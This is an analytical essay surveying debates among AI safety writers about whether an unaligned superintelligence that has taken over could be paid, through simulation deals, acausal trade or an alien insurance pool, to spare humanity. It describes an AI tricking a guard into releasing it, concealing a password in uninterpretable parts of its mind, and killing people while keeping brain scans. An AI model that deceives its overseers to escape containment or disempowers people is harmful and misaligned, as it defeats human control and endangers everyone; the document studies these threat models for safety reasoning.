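The hope Soares attacked comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents who use logical decision theory and can predict each other will cooperate, because each knows that the other would defect against a defector. Some people conclude that such an agent is friendly to anyone it meets, but Soares answers that it would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since the rock will cooperate regardless. People who release an AI without knowing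 what it will do are in the position of the rock. The agent might still treat the rock well if most of the players it expected to meet would punish it for defecting, but Soares doubts that such players control much of the universe's wealth.

People might try to bargain before they let the AI out. Soares imagines a guard who offers to release a paperclip maximizer from a sealed computer in exchange for half the universe. He expects a real AI to trick the guard, but supposes for the sake of argument that it can't. The guard reads the code and estimates a 50 per cent chance that the AI will keep its word. That makes the deal worth a quarter of the universe on average, so the guard releases the AI, which then keeps everything. Honesty would have gained the AI nothing, because the guard would also have released a traitor that looked the same.

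Honesty would benefit the AI only if the guard could tell an honest AI from every dishonest one that resembles it, and the AI has reason to make that hard. Soares suggests the AI could hide a password in a part of its mind that the guard doesn't understand. Alien superintelligences could find the password and trade with the AI safely, while the AI went on cheating anyone who couldn't find it. Soares adds that a person who understood an AI well enough to verify its promise could probably build one that helped people without a bargain.

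One reader complained that Soares spent much of the essay on deals for half the universe, when most supporters of such deals hope for a tiny share. Soares estimates that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of what an AI from Earth could reach, so giving one up would be worthwhile if the AI saw even that small a chance that its release had depended on its honesty. He thinks a superintelligence could rule out even that chance. He likens the evidence it would need to about 75 coin tosses (80 would be closer), and the AI might get it by observing that the guard had looked in the wrong place.

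The simulation deal avoids the guard's problem because simulators with superintelligent help watch what the AI does and then check its commitment. Soares considered a version in which people run the simulations using the half of the universe that the AI hands over. An AI that keeps everything then scores 1, while one that hands over half and gets back 1 per cent scores 0.51. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi agrees that this version fails and proposes that the worlds where people kept control compensate the AI instead. It remains to be settled how much the AI would lose by sparing Earth and whether those worlds have enough resources to make up for it.

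### What it costs to spare the Earth

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm or shell). Some optimists argue that the solar system is so large that the AI would have no use for the Earth's share of the light. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a hole for it would reduce the AI's energy by that fraction. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues that an AI would not give up even this small share just because it had plenty, any more than Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, would send you $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, just because he is rich.

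People might not be able to earn the money either. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both countries go on existing. The result doesn't show that people could produce more with $77 worth of sunlight than the AI could, and if they can't, the AI does better by taking the sunlight. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

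Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, about $100 million by one estimate, and that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already have. Yudkowsky had claimed only that a powerful agent doesn't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He allows that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. An AI's great wealth is therefore little reason to expect it to spare people. It would have to care about them somewhat, which other writers think it might, or be paid.

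The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a minimum, because it treats the Sun as a point. For the Earth to see the whole solar disc, a gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. It would let through about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. Almost all of that light would miss the Earth, so the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. The gap would also have to move with the Earth. To avoid steering collectors out of the way, the AI could leave a permanent gap all the way round the Sun, which would let through about 0.7 per cent of the light, still a tiny loss for an AI with billions of galaxies in reach.

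Delay would be a far greater loss. The fastest way to launch probes might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that, because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one five-billionth of the total. Rival civilizations would increase the loss, since they would claim more space in the meantime. Matolcsi assumes that the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, and concludes that a year's delay would forfeit at most one part in 100 million. The limit should be closer to three parts in 100 million, because volume grows as the cube of distance.

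An AI might not mind the delay. Matolcsi thinks a sensible AI would want time to make sure it could control its own probes, and it could build its factories on Mars meanwhile. If it did mind, he would have the simulators find out how much it expected to lose and promise significantly more. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. If humanity succeeded as often as it failed, that would cover about three years of delay, even with the larger payment.

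### How rare the successful branches might be

Soares thinks success may be far rarer than that. He points out that a 20 per cent chance of success may mean a 20 per cent chance that people succeed in nearly all the branches that split off from now and an 80 per cent chance that they fail in nearly all of them, rather than success in 20 per cent of the branches. If nearly all fail, each even-odds quantum event that has to go people's way halves the weight of the surviving branches. If they needed 75 such events, the survivors would have 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, of the total weight. He argues that they would then struggle to buy back a single star for the losers, even if they spent everything.

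The inequality from the simulation deal confirms this for a star. If *p* is the share of worlds that succeed, each successful world must promise more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times what an AI loses. When *p* is 2⁻⁷⁵, that is about 4 × 10²² stars for every star an AI gives up. Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies, which at a hundred billion stars each contain only about 1.5 × 10²¹ stars.

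But Matolcsi asks only for a planet, and the Earth has 1/333,000 of the Sun's mass. If the AI cares only about quantities of matter, the survivors could buy back an Earth at those odds with less than 0.01% of what they own. The table applies the same inequality to other costs and shows how many coincidences, each with a 50% chance, humanity could need before the survivors could no longer pay.

| What sparing people costs the AI | Share of what it could reach | Coincidences, if survivors spend everything | Coincidences, if they spend one ten-millionth |
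|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's matter | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 89 | 65 |
| One star | 7 × 10⁻²² | 70 | 47 |
| A year's delay, no rivals | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 | 9 |
| A year's delay, rivals 100 million light years away | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 | 2 |

The argument about 75 coincidences depends heavily on whether an AI can spare people without slowing down. If it can, even very rare survivors can pay. If it can't, survivors who spend a ten-millionth need a success rate of at least about 0.2 per cent if they have no rivals, or about 23 per cent if they do.

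Matolcsi and Soares at first misunderstood each other about when to start counting branches. Soares had written of the "last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean the final 60 seconds. Soares explained that choosing a starting point involves a tradeoff. Branches that split off shortly before the takeover contain people who remember us and care about us in particular, but nearly all of those people die too. Branches that split off generations earlier include more survivors, but those survivors have many more failed worlds to think about. Matolcsi saw no reason to start from the present, because any civilization similar enough to ours to think of the deal could pay, even one that split off 200 years ago.

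He also argued that Soares could not consistently hold such a low figure and still work on AI safety. Small accidents, such as an illness, change how much work a person does. If all the accidents of the coming years together could raise humanity's chances by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, one person's work could do no more, and that person should buy bed nets against malaria instead. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave an example in which Soares's whole career lowers the risk by one in ten billion. Soares's birth depended on roughly one quantum event, so a few lucky events decades ago could have produced more people like him. Greenblatt concluded that success must be much more common than 2⁻⁷⁵.

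Soares replied that people can sensibly work on a problem whose outcome is already fixed if they don't know which way it is fixed. That is a fair answer. Greenblatt's figure is an average over worlds where the problem is easy, hard or finely balanced, and the AI that considers the deal is in a world where people failed. Greenblatt admitted that this made the argument a bit messy. Even at his one in ten billion, survivors could easily give ten billion planets to buy back an Earth, but to pay for a year's delay they would need 30 billion galaxies, twice as many as they could reach.

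Soares said he had given 2⁻⁷⁵ as the point at which buying a star becomes impossible, not as his estimate of humanity's odds. He thought it very likely that fewer than 75 lucky events would have been enough to save humanity 50 years ago, since they could have changed who was born. If we are doomed, his best guess was that saving us now would take more than 75, but he had not thought about it much and was open to argument. Matolcsi granted that at odds of one in a billion, it becomes hard to pay an AI for a year's delay.

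### Odds before and after the answer is known

Even if survivors are that rare, an insurance contract might help if the parties agree to it before they know who will need it. Greenblatt imagines planets that each see a 50 per cent chance of a takeover. With more thought, each could learn that its true risk is either 99.99999 per cent or almost nothing. Before learning this, they would all want a deal in which the lucky ones rescue the unlucky ones, but afterwards the lucky ones would have no selfish reason to help.

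Decision theorists study this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin, and it comes up tails. It asks you for $100 and says that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it expected you to pay on tails. You pay if you follow the policy that looked best before the toss, and refuse if you consider only the situation you are in now. Greenblatt replaces the coin with the twentieth digit of pi, which anyone could look up. He thinks the case for paying is the same, and that whether AI is hard to align is the same kind of fact as the digit.

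Soares doesn't think paying requires an earlier promise, and he agrees that ignoring a digit of pi may be reasonable. He would compare what the predictor offers for a decision that doesn't depend on the fact with what knowing the fact is worth. An agent would need a very large payment to ignore how competent its civilization is, because that matters to almost everything it does. An offer that lapses if you think too hard about it also looks like a swindle. He suspects that capable civilizations would see us as trying to wish ourselves into a healthier insurance pool.

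Another commenter answered that the AI built by a successful civilization, not people on Earth, would make the decision. That AI could reason well even if its makers were foolish, so it could ignore their competence as easily as it could ignore a digit of pi. This answers the objection that we would be asking the payer to reason badly. But if aligning AI is too hard for any humanity like ours, there is no successful civilization like ours to build the payer. An AI that cares only about worlds that exist would then see that nobody was going to pay it. One of the people who discussed commitments with Matolcsi held that only worlds that exist matter.

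Matolcsi has three ideas for keeping the AI unsure whether successful humans exist:

- The simulators could make some simulated civilizations more disorganized than ours, so that an AI would suspect that more capable humans exist outside.
- They could simulate small universes, so that an AI would suspect that the real one is far larger and that its owners can easily afford the reward.
- They could interfere with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it wrongly concludes that humans almost never succeed, and then no AI could fully trust that conclusion.

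He is unsure whether tampering with a mind in this way is ethical. The other two ideas would work only on an AI already willing to consider that it might be in a simulation.

### Whether survivors can find the right losers

Soares also doubted that the survivors would know whom to pay. One per cent of failed worlds might end in paperclips and another 1 per cent in giant gold obelisks, so people who never met our AI would have to guess what it wanted. Matolcsi replied that the survivors could simulate how such AIs come about and pay each kind in proportion to how often it arises. If obelisk-makers take over 1 per cent of the worlds, they would get about 1 per cent of the payments, and each AI could expect the same return as if all of them wanted paperclips.

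Soares then argued that the survivors would sample the wrong histories. After gas released from a corner of a chamber has spread out, you can easily describe a plausible arrangement of it, but almost none of those arrangements would return to the corner if you ran time backwards. In the same way, survivors could invent endless plausible histories that end in an AI takeover, but nearly all of them would never have happened. If the survivors had to choose among 2ᴺ times as many histories as physics really produces, a real AI would think it about 2ᴺ times less likely that it was in one of their simulations, and no number of planets could make up for that.

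Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. Suppose people succeed in half of all branches and run two simulations for each success. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a new AI should assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its creator is called Sam Altman. Both facts would have been very hard to predict, but equally hard in a simulation and in reality, so the AI's odds should stay the same.

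Neither convinced the other, and Matolcsi offered a $100 bet, to be decided by judges they both trusted. While they were privately working out the terms, Soares changed his mind. He publicly called his argument "straightforwardly incorrect", because the simulators are part of a real branch and their simulations share its weight. The simulators could also avoid inventing histories by waiting until living aliens in their region were about to launch an AI and using that case as the sample.

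At least one other commenter still thought the original objection was sound. Soares maintained his wider point, which was that if survivors can find a real AI that has destroyed its makers, they don't need to fool it with a simulation. He argued that they could instead buy back a record of the people it killed, and that any other aliens could do the same.

### Waiting to find out

An AI could also put off the decision. One commenter suggested that it might leave people alive until it could run powerful simulations of its own, then work out whether anyone would reward it, and kill the people if not. It would not give up much sunlight by waiting, because a swarm would take most of the sunlight only late in its construction.

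By then, though, the AI would already have held back its early industrial growth, which is probably the largest sacrifice involved in sparing people. According to a reply in the same discussion, most of the expected loss would come in that period, and the AI could greatly reduce it by killing everyone and keeping scans of their brains, though people obviously don't want that.

Matolcsi's rules are meant to prevent this delay. A simulated AI that investigates before binding itself loses its ten planets, which deters an AI that thinks it may be in such a simulation. Soares's ideal reasoner, which chooses one policy for all its copies, would gain nothing by waiting, because learning which copy it is would not change the best policy. The rules matter for less ideal AIs that take simulators seriously but act only on what they currently know. If one of those expects its older self to know better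 than the simulators, it spares people for now without committing to spare them later.

### Better uses for the planets

Even survivors who could pay might prefer to use their resources differently. Soares guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, for the same reason that two people have more fun in one room than in separate rooms. Making half a universe of paperclips in exchange for half a universe of people elsewhere would then be a loss, even before counting the resources needed to arrange the trade. He adds that anyone who wants more flourishing civilizations would use the fewest resources by building them where friendly AIs are already in charge.

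Any buyer who wants the greatest total should agree, but Matolcsi never counted on such buyers. He expects that in a good future, the minority who would pay will be free to do so. He also accused Soares and Yudkowsky of inconsistency. They tell people that AI will very probably kill their children, he wrote, but would not give up a billionth of the future to reduce that chance. If they cared only about humanity's cosmic potential, he thought, they should say so.

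Some commenters shared his priorities. One would gladly take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including loved ones, over a 99 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of any other outcome, however good. This commenter saw almost no difference between two trillion people living together and the same number split into two groups. Another commenter replied that this confuses the people one would enjoy meeting with the people whose lives matter.

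A different commenter doubted that future people would give up small fractions of their wealth so readily. We are generous with a hundred-millionth of our money partly because we soon run out of good ways to spend it. People who valued every extra galaxy as much as the one before would mind losing one just as much however many they had. This is a good reason not to count on a majority, but the deal needs only a small minority who are willing, as long as they own enough. One ten-millionth of 15 billion galaxies is 1,500, so they would need to be wealthy by the standards of their time or fairly numerous.

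Rescuers would also have to outbid others. Soares expects AIs in other failed branches to make offers too, such as turning their last two planets into paperclips if our AI turns its last one into staples. Matolcsi expects people to outbid these AIs, as with rival simulators. An AI that wants staples would never give up two planets to get one planet of staples, unless its own branch carried less weight than ours.

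### An insurance pool

Because human survivors are rare, Greenblatt looks to aliens. Those who evolved as we did would also face the danger of AI, and many would want to avoid extermination. He guesses that evolved life ends up controlling about half of all resources. He thinks the AIs in most takeovers would spare people in exchange for about a hundred-millionth of the resources at stake, so a shared pool to pay them would work even if evolved life held only a thousandth. Members need not sign anything or know of each other. Each only has to become the kind of civilization that, if it avoids an AI takeover, pays the AIs that took over the others.

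Greenblatt argues that enough members would survive even if the chance of AI takeover were as high as 85 per cent. At those odds, he would still expect more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that look about as competent as ours to keep control, even if aligning AI turned out to be harder than in nine-tenths of the possibilities. His own estimate of the chance of takeover is 35 per cent, and he expects about 30 per cent of these civilizations to keep control if alignment is that hard.

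Soares compared Earth to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join a cancer insurance pool. Insurers call this adverse selection, because the people keenest to join are those most likely to claim, while healthier people keep out. Greenblatt replied that you could join at ten, before you start smoking. In his example, everyone has a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy, and nearly everyone would promise a millionth of that wealth in return for good health care if they stay poor.

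Soares also objects that joining an insurance pool early doesn't help if all its members fail together. Suppose each civilization has a 15 per cent chance of success. If their fates are independent, 15 in every 100 succeed and can easily pay for the other 85. If they all depend on one fact, such as how hard it is to align AI, there is a 15 per cent chance that nobody needs the insurance and an 85 per cent chance that nobody can pay. Soares thinks the second case may be close to the truth, and that pooling with aliens as doomed as we are would add little. Greenblatt expected Soares to see failures as highly correlated, but argued that the pool needs only one success in a thousand.

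Soares set out what such a pool might pay. If members pledge a millionth of their resources, one in a thousand survives, and distance and other losses take all but a thousandth of the rest, each failed world gets a trillionth of a universe. That is about 1.5 billion stars, but an AI would lose 200 times as much by delaying for a year, so the payment would cover less than two days. Without the losses to distance and other factors, it would cover five years, or about 12 days if there were rivals. As with human survivors, the pool can easily pay for the Earth itself but may not be able to pay for the delay.

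Soares also thinks that capable civilizations would have better ways to insure themselves than rescuing strangers. If a civilization contained a few rogues with a small chance of launching a dangerous AI, it could work out what that AI would want and make a deal with it directly. Rescuers might also bargain for the wrong thing, such as a budget of wishes for each person, which many people would not survive.

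Greenblatt thought the pool had a good chance of working but said it could fail in many ways. Another commenter gave a 30 per cent chance that some such insurance would substantially save humanity if nothing cheaper did. Soares eventually conceded that the share of aliens who would act because of something like a contract is "not vanishingly small". He still expected most of what happens to us after a takeover to depend on aliens who come across the AI and want us for their own reasons.

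## Whether outsiders would step in, and whether that would be good for us

The schemes described so far need somebody on Earth to act, whether by writing an AI's goals, publishing a promise or pointing a radio dish. Some people hope for rescue without any such action, because they think powerful beings may already be watching us and would not let the worst happen.

### Hoping that someone is watching

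One hope rests on a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old galaxy. They might already be here and keeping mostly out of sight. Miller and avturchin think such observers would be unlikely to let us build a paperclip maximizer that could consume the galaxy. Even if they didn't like us, they would have a reason to stop it, because they live in the galaxy too.

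But watchers with this motive want to stop the AI, and they can do that without saving us. Miller and avturchin admit that it is unclear whether the aliens would step in peacefully or annihilate us. The aliens could sterilize the Earth before anyone finished the AI, or let the AI kill everybody and then destroy it as it left the solar system. There may also be no watchers, since quiet neighbours are rare in Hanson's model of expanding civilizations.

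In another version, the watchers are simulators. Miller and avturchin wonder why we live so close to what may be the most important event in history. They suggest that most of history may be fake, and that we may be in a simulation designed to see how the arrival of superintelligence turns out.

People who want to see how something turns out have a reason not to interfere. One forum writer, discussing what AI safety researchers should do if the world proves stranger than it looks, responds to the hope of rescue by asking, "Why are they running a simulation where we have to solve alignment?" The writer thinks a simulation like ours is more likely to be research than a video game or a utopia. If so, its operators may need a solution to alignment themselves, in which case they would have none to give us, and stepping in early would spoil the experiment.

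The writer adds that, judging by history, we shouldn't rely on such beings to save us before things get too bad. Nobody stopped the Black Death or the world wars. That is strong evidence against watchers who prevent human suffering whenever they can. It is weak evidence against watchers who would act only to prevent extinction, because humanity has not yet died out, and no evidence against watchers who guard the galaxy, because a plague on Earth doesn't threaten them.

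*The alien simulation meme doesn't make sense* argues that aliens could not safely simulate the launch of a powerful AI. The AI might guess that it was in a simulation, learn something about the aliens' world, and offer them whatever they most wanted in exchange for letting it out. The aliens would then face the danger they were trying to study. This should not worry a civilization whose own superintelligence could contain a young one, but simulators who still need a solution to alignment have no such protection. If they were careful, they would switch the simulation off as soon as an AI inside it became dangerous, and we would disappear with it.

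The forum writer concludes that a strange world is rarely a reason to change one's work. If a UFO lands in your backyard and its crew invite you on a magical adventure that won't help with alignment, the writer thinks you should decline and get back to work. One reader would go, thinking the adventure more likely than ordinary work to lead to a decisive role, but made an exception for people already making substantial progress. Another pointed out that a flexible system of magic, or control of the simulation offered as the reward for a quest, might be a quicker route to a good future than alignment research, so people should at least investigate strange events before going back to work. Both objections require something strange to turn up, so neither changes what people should do if a watcher stays hidden.

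### What the rescuers would value

Outsiders who did step in might run our part of the universe as they liked. In 2022 Soares, with help from Rob Bensinger, tried to say how good that would be by sorting possible futures for "our region" into seven grades. By "our region" he meant everything we could reach before cosmic expansion or another civilization's borders stopped us.

| Grade | What it means |
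|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95 per cent of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling our region with glorious, merely human civilizations |
| Pretty Good | It is worse than that, but at least as good as filling our region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | It is worse than that, but no worse than an empty region, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
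| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience, as in a region full of paperclips |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty region |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

He then gave rough odds for four scenarios. In one, humans learn to aim superintelligence at what they would ideally want, and in another they never build it. In a third, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem turns up tomorrow and takes over. In the last, humans launch a misaligned AI.

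Soares ranks four scenarios by how good he expects the future to be. Humans with aligned superintelligence come first, almost by definition. One reader complained that this amounts to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Humans who never build superintelligence come second and aliens third. Misaligned AI comes last, and by default leaves what Soares calls a valueless wasteland. He has a vague intuition that value falls by a large factor at each step. He expects most futures under aliens to be Pretty Good or one of the two kinds of Meh, and gives Strong Dystopia less than a 0.5 per cent chance in any of the four scenarios. These numbers are his opinion, and he calls them off-the-cuff and unstable.

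Soares rates the aliens lower partly because they may not be conscious. He argues that something can pursue a goal very effectively without any inner life, and gives the example of a time machine that tries random sequences of actions, resetting the universe each time until one fills it with paperclips. Anyone watching the surviving history would see what looked like brilliant planning, though the machine never thinks. He suspects that human consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolution. He gives odds of one to two, or one to three, that many rather than few advanced alien species are conscious, and thinks there is about a one in four chance that his model contains a huge mistake. The overall chance that many are conscious is therefore between 19 and 50 per cent, depending on how likely that is if his model is wrong.

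Aliens might also want things that mean nothing to us, but they would probably still have more in common with us than a misaligned AI would, because evolution shaped them too. Soares thinks this makes them better successors on average, but it also makes extreme outcomes more likely. A conscious species that shares some of our concerns might care about suffering and want more of it, whereas a paperclip maximizer would be indifferent to it.

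He guesses that most aliens would not be happy to see us, and that many would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker. He expects a smaller fraction to be friendly. He is relaxed about meeting them because he imagines humans arriving with an aligned superintelligence and the same level of technology, when both sides would gain more from trade than from war. A humanity that needs rescuing would be much weaker than the aliens, so only the friendly ones would be any use to it.

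Watchers could also save us by stopping anyone on Earth from ever building superintelligence. Soares uses a simulator who does this to help readers imagine his second scenario, though he considers it unrealistic. We would survive, but he thinks our future would be orders of magnitude worse than one with an aligned superintelligence. The rescue would also have to last, because he gives four-to-one odds that, without superintelligence, we would eventually be overrun by aliens or an AI they had built.

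He concludes that we shouldn't destroy ourselves and hope that aliens will make good use of our region. He expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, so whatever we had built would take a great many stars before anyone else could reach them.

### The view from behind the veil

Christiano is more willing to let a friendly alien AI take over the Earth, because "from behind the veil of ignorance we might have been in their place", as Barnett quotes him in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*. The veil is the philosopher John Rawls's device for finding fair rules, in which people choose how their society will work without knowing their own position in it. In Christiano's version, you don't know whether you will belong to a civilization that solves alignment or to one that fails.

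From behind that veil, it makes sense to agree that civilizations about to fail should give way to those that succeeded, because a misaligned AI will otherwise take what they have. Under this rule, a civilization that succeeds gets more room, while one that fails gets nothing unless the newcomers happen to be kind. The rule therefore suits people who want as much of the universe as possible to go to somebody's idea of a good life, but offers little to people who mainly want their families to survive.

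Christiano applies the argument only if our prospects look worse than average. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If he is right, anyone who gives humanity less than a two-thirds chance of avoiding this should think our prospects are worse than average. But civilizations that broadcast programs may not be typical, since conquerors have the best reason to send them.

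Christiano says that whether to take such a cooperative attitude to aliens is a complicated question. Apart from the moral argument, he thinks it relatively likely that some form of acausal trade justifies this attitude. Barnett reports that Wei Dai, whose work helped start logical decision theory, remains sceptical of the argument, but doesn't give Dai's reasons. The question hardly arises for Barnett, because he expects alignment to go fairly well by default.

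An obvious reason for doubt is that the senders' success may be worth little to us. In a similar debate, about handing the universe to a simulated civilization that had turned out well, one commenter argued that anyone who preferred this to a 10 per cent risk of extinction must be hoping that the civilization already roughly shared our values. Soares makes the point more generally. He wants a future with many kinds of mind, and would rather share the universe with aliens than have it all to ourselves. But he regards that open-mindedness as a human value that aliens may not share, and he denies that any standard exists apart from the values of whoever is judging. Bostrom doubts that our species is better at finding moral truths than the typical member of the cosmic host, so he has more reason to be content with Christiano's bargain.

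### What a rescue would save

Even rescuers who were kind and able to help might differ greatly in what they saved. In its basic form, the simulation deal keeps people alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years, but almost all of the cosmic endowment would go to the AI. If eight billion people lived at any one time, each for a hundred years, a billion years would allow for 80 quadrillion lives, several hundred thousand times as many as there have been so far.

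Other rescues would preserve only recorded brain states. Examples are Matolcsi's partial payment for running scans in a virtual world and Soares's suggestion that kind aliens might buy scans from the AI. Anyone who thinks a person survives as a copy can regard such a rescue as nearly as good as sparing the Earth, while anyone who doesn't would conclude that everyone had died and the copies were other people with their memories.

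A radio message would save even less. The 100 gigabytes that one commenter hoped to send under *Plan E for AI Doom* come to about 12 bytes for each person alive, enough to spell a name. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between cells, so the whole message could not describe even one brain in detail. Recipients could learn what people were like, and perhaps make new ones, but they could not bring back any particular person.

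Bostrom's cookies are a partial exception. In the corrected version of his example, they would protect the people here and also leave a hundred galaxies, a billionth of the total, for human purposes. Under Christiano's bargain, by contrast, the endowment might go to beings with decent values while nobody on Earth survives.

Whether any of this is enough depends on what you think is bad about extinction. On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, and the main harm of a takeover is that everyone alive dies. Sparing the Earth then prevents nearly all of that harm. For a total utilitarian, one planet is a tiny part of what is at stake. If the number of good lives rises in proportion to the number of stars, and about 1.5 × 10²¹ stars are within reach, she would prefer a one-in-a-billion-trillion increase in the chance of keeping everything to a guaranteed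 rescue of the Earth.

Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, argues that discovering alien life should radically change how people think about existential risk if they care about non-human animals and give future lives the same or nearly the same weight as present ones. If aliens will fill the universe with worthwhile lives anyway, much less is lost when humans go extinct. One critic objected that an AI could kill the aliens too, and that aliens have at best an even chance of existing. Miller and avturchin also worry about the danger to aliens, writing that letting a misaligned AI spread could be a moral catastrophe trillions of times worse than anything people have done, because we would be gambling with every living world in our region. By that reasoning, watchers who destroyed the Earth to stop the AI might have done the right thing.

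### Rescues that could be worse than death

Some people might prefer not to be rescued. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* lists several ways aliens could cause suffering on a very large scale (*s-risks*). They might take away our control over our own lives, farm people for labour or experiments, change our bodies or minds into alien forms, or torture us for pleasure. They might also mistreat us by accident, through miscommunication, incompetence, indifference or ignorance. The list concerns invaders, but rescuers would have the same power over us.

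Soares thinks cruel aliens are fairly rare, though he notes that the human example shows a conscious species can be sadistic, and that one species is a very small sample. Accidents are the more likely danger in a rescue, because even kind rescuers can cause them. Aliens who rebuilt people from a radio message would know only what they learned from the message about how much sleep, light or company people need, and they might not recognize distress.

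The danger is greatest for people who exist only as brain scans. Whoever holds a scan can copy it, alter it and run it for as long as they like, and the person cannot escape even by dying. People whom the AI leaves alone on Earth keep far more control, which is a reason to prefer Matolcsi's basic deal to the versions that would take fewer of the AI's resources. Signalling to more civilizations raises the chance of reaching a cruel one as well as a kind one, so it doesn't remove the danger.

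Whether rescue is worth the risk depends on how bad you think cruelty would be, as well as how likely it is. If a tortured life is a hundred times as bad as a good life is good, being rebuilt by strangers is worth the risk only if they are at least a hundred times as likely to be kind as cruel. Soares's figure of under 0.5 per cent doesn't settle this, because it covers only futures about as bad as physics allows, and a life could be well worth avoiding in a future much less bad than that.

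People who care mainly about preventing suffering have even less to gain from a rescue. One forum commenter with this view would be happy with whatever a misaligned AI did, as long as it didn't create much more suffering. A universe of paperclips would meet that condition, but a rescue might lead to much more suffering.

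## The charge that this is giving up

Someone could welcome a rescue and still think it a mistake to plan for one. Critics make four complaints about planning for outside help: it assumes defeat from the start, takes effort from direct work, makes people complacent, and makes everyone who worries about AI look foolish. A proposal can deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others.

### Who makes which complaint

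The 2023 call for help openly assumes defeat. It concedes that hostile aliens who noticed us would kill us, then adds, "But if we're going to die from the AGI anyway, who cares?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI capable of taking over.) Yet it begins with the ordinary ways of reducing the risk, speeding up alignment research and slowing down work that makes AI more capable, and presents the radio message as a neglected addition to them. *Plan E for AI Doom* denies taking the view that everything is hopeless. It asks what would be useful even if extinction were certain, on the grounds that it would be awkward if the world ended and nobody had asked.

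The complaint about wasted effort comes mainly from commenters. One thought the effort or money needed for the Plan E broadcast would do more good if it went toward even short-term benefits. A critic of Miller and avturchin's warning to aliens would rather have used the resources to save a life in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither said that AI safety research would lose out, but the same reasoning applies to it, since researchers who work on these plans have less time for safety research.

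In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi supports the simulation deal but warns against complacency. People on both sides worry about credibility. The critic who preferred saving lives in Africa called the warning broadcast "a whimsical sci-fi idea", and Christiano, who is friendlier to strange ideas, had worried about credibility when he discussed Yudkowsky's warning against modelling hostile minds.

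None of these people uses the words "giving up" about outside help. Readers aimed that charge at Yudkowsky, who wrote the fullest argument against Hail Marys, over his slogan "death with dignity". One said that adopting such a goal was, on an emotional level, "tantamount to giving up", and another thought it sounded like peaceful resignation.

### Yudkowsky and the convenient miracle

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on 1 April 2022. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and Soares work. The title was a joke, and so was an answer near the end that half pretended the rest of the post was a joke too. A colleague who had checked with Yudkowsky and Soares explained that the rest was serious, and that MIRI had obviously not decided to stop trying to reduce the risk.

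In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish understands Yudkowsky to be arguing that humanity is very likely doomed, because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. On this reading, people should maximize the log odds of survival by thinking of their task as helping humanity die with dignity.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit. Going from 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent is one bit, and so is going from 50 per cent to 67. In percentage points the second improvement is about 167 times as large, which is why a person who puts humanity's chances near zero may feel that no project is worth the trouble. Counting in bits makes small gains easier to see, and they add up. Ten one-bit projects would take a 0.1 per cent chance to about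 50 per cent. Yudkowsky warned readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected a few more bits, a lot of bad news, and then death. But he thought it ridiculous to read his slogan, "death with dignity", as advice to accept death, since accepting it would not improve the odds.

He mainly criticizes a habit of thought in which someone looks at the situation honestly, sees no way out, and then picks an assumption under which there would be one and plans as if it were true. They reason that if things are as bad as they look, we are dead anyway, so there is no harm in planning for the case where they are not. The call for help relies on almost exactly this reasoning.

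One problem with this approach is that people who allow themselves one such assumption tend to allow themselves more. Three independent assumptions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true, would all hold in only one world in a thousand. One reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that you can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. The plan may also do damage in all the worlds where the assumption is false, and people who pick different assumptions will get in each other's way.

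Yudkowsky's other reason is that people who assume a particular miracle are badly placed to notice or use one that actually happens. By a miracle he means some way in which his picture of the situation turns out to be wrong for the better. He thinks such surprises happen and that humanity may get lucky, but that they are much less likely to happen exactly where somebody needs one.

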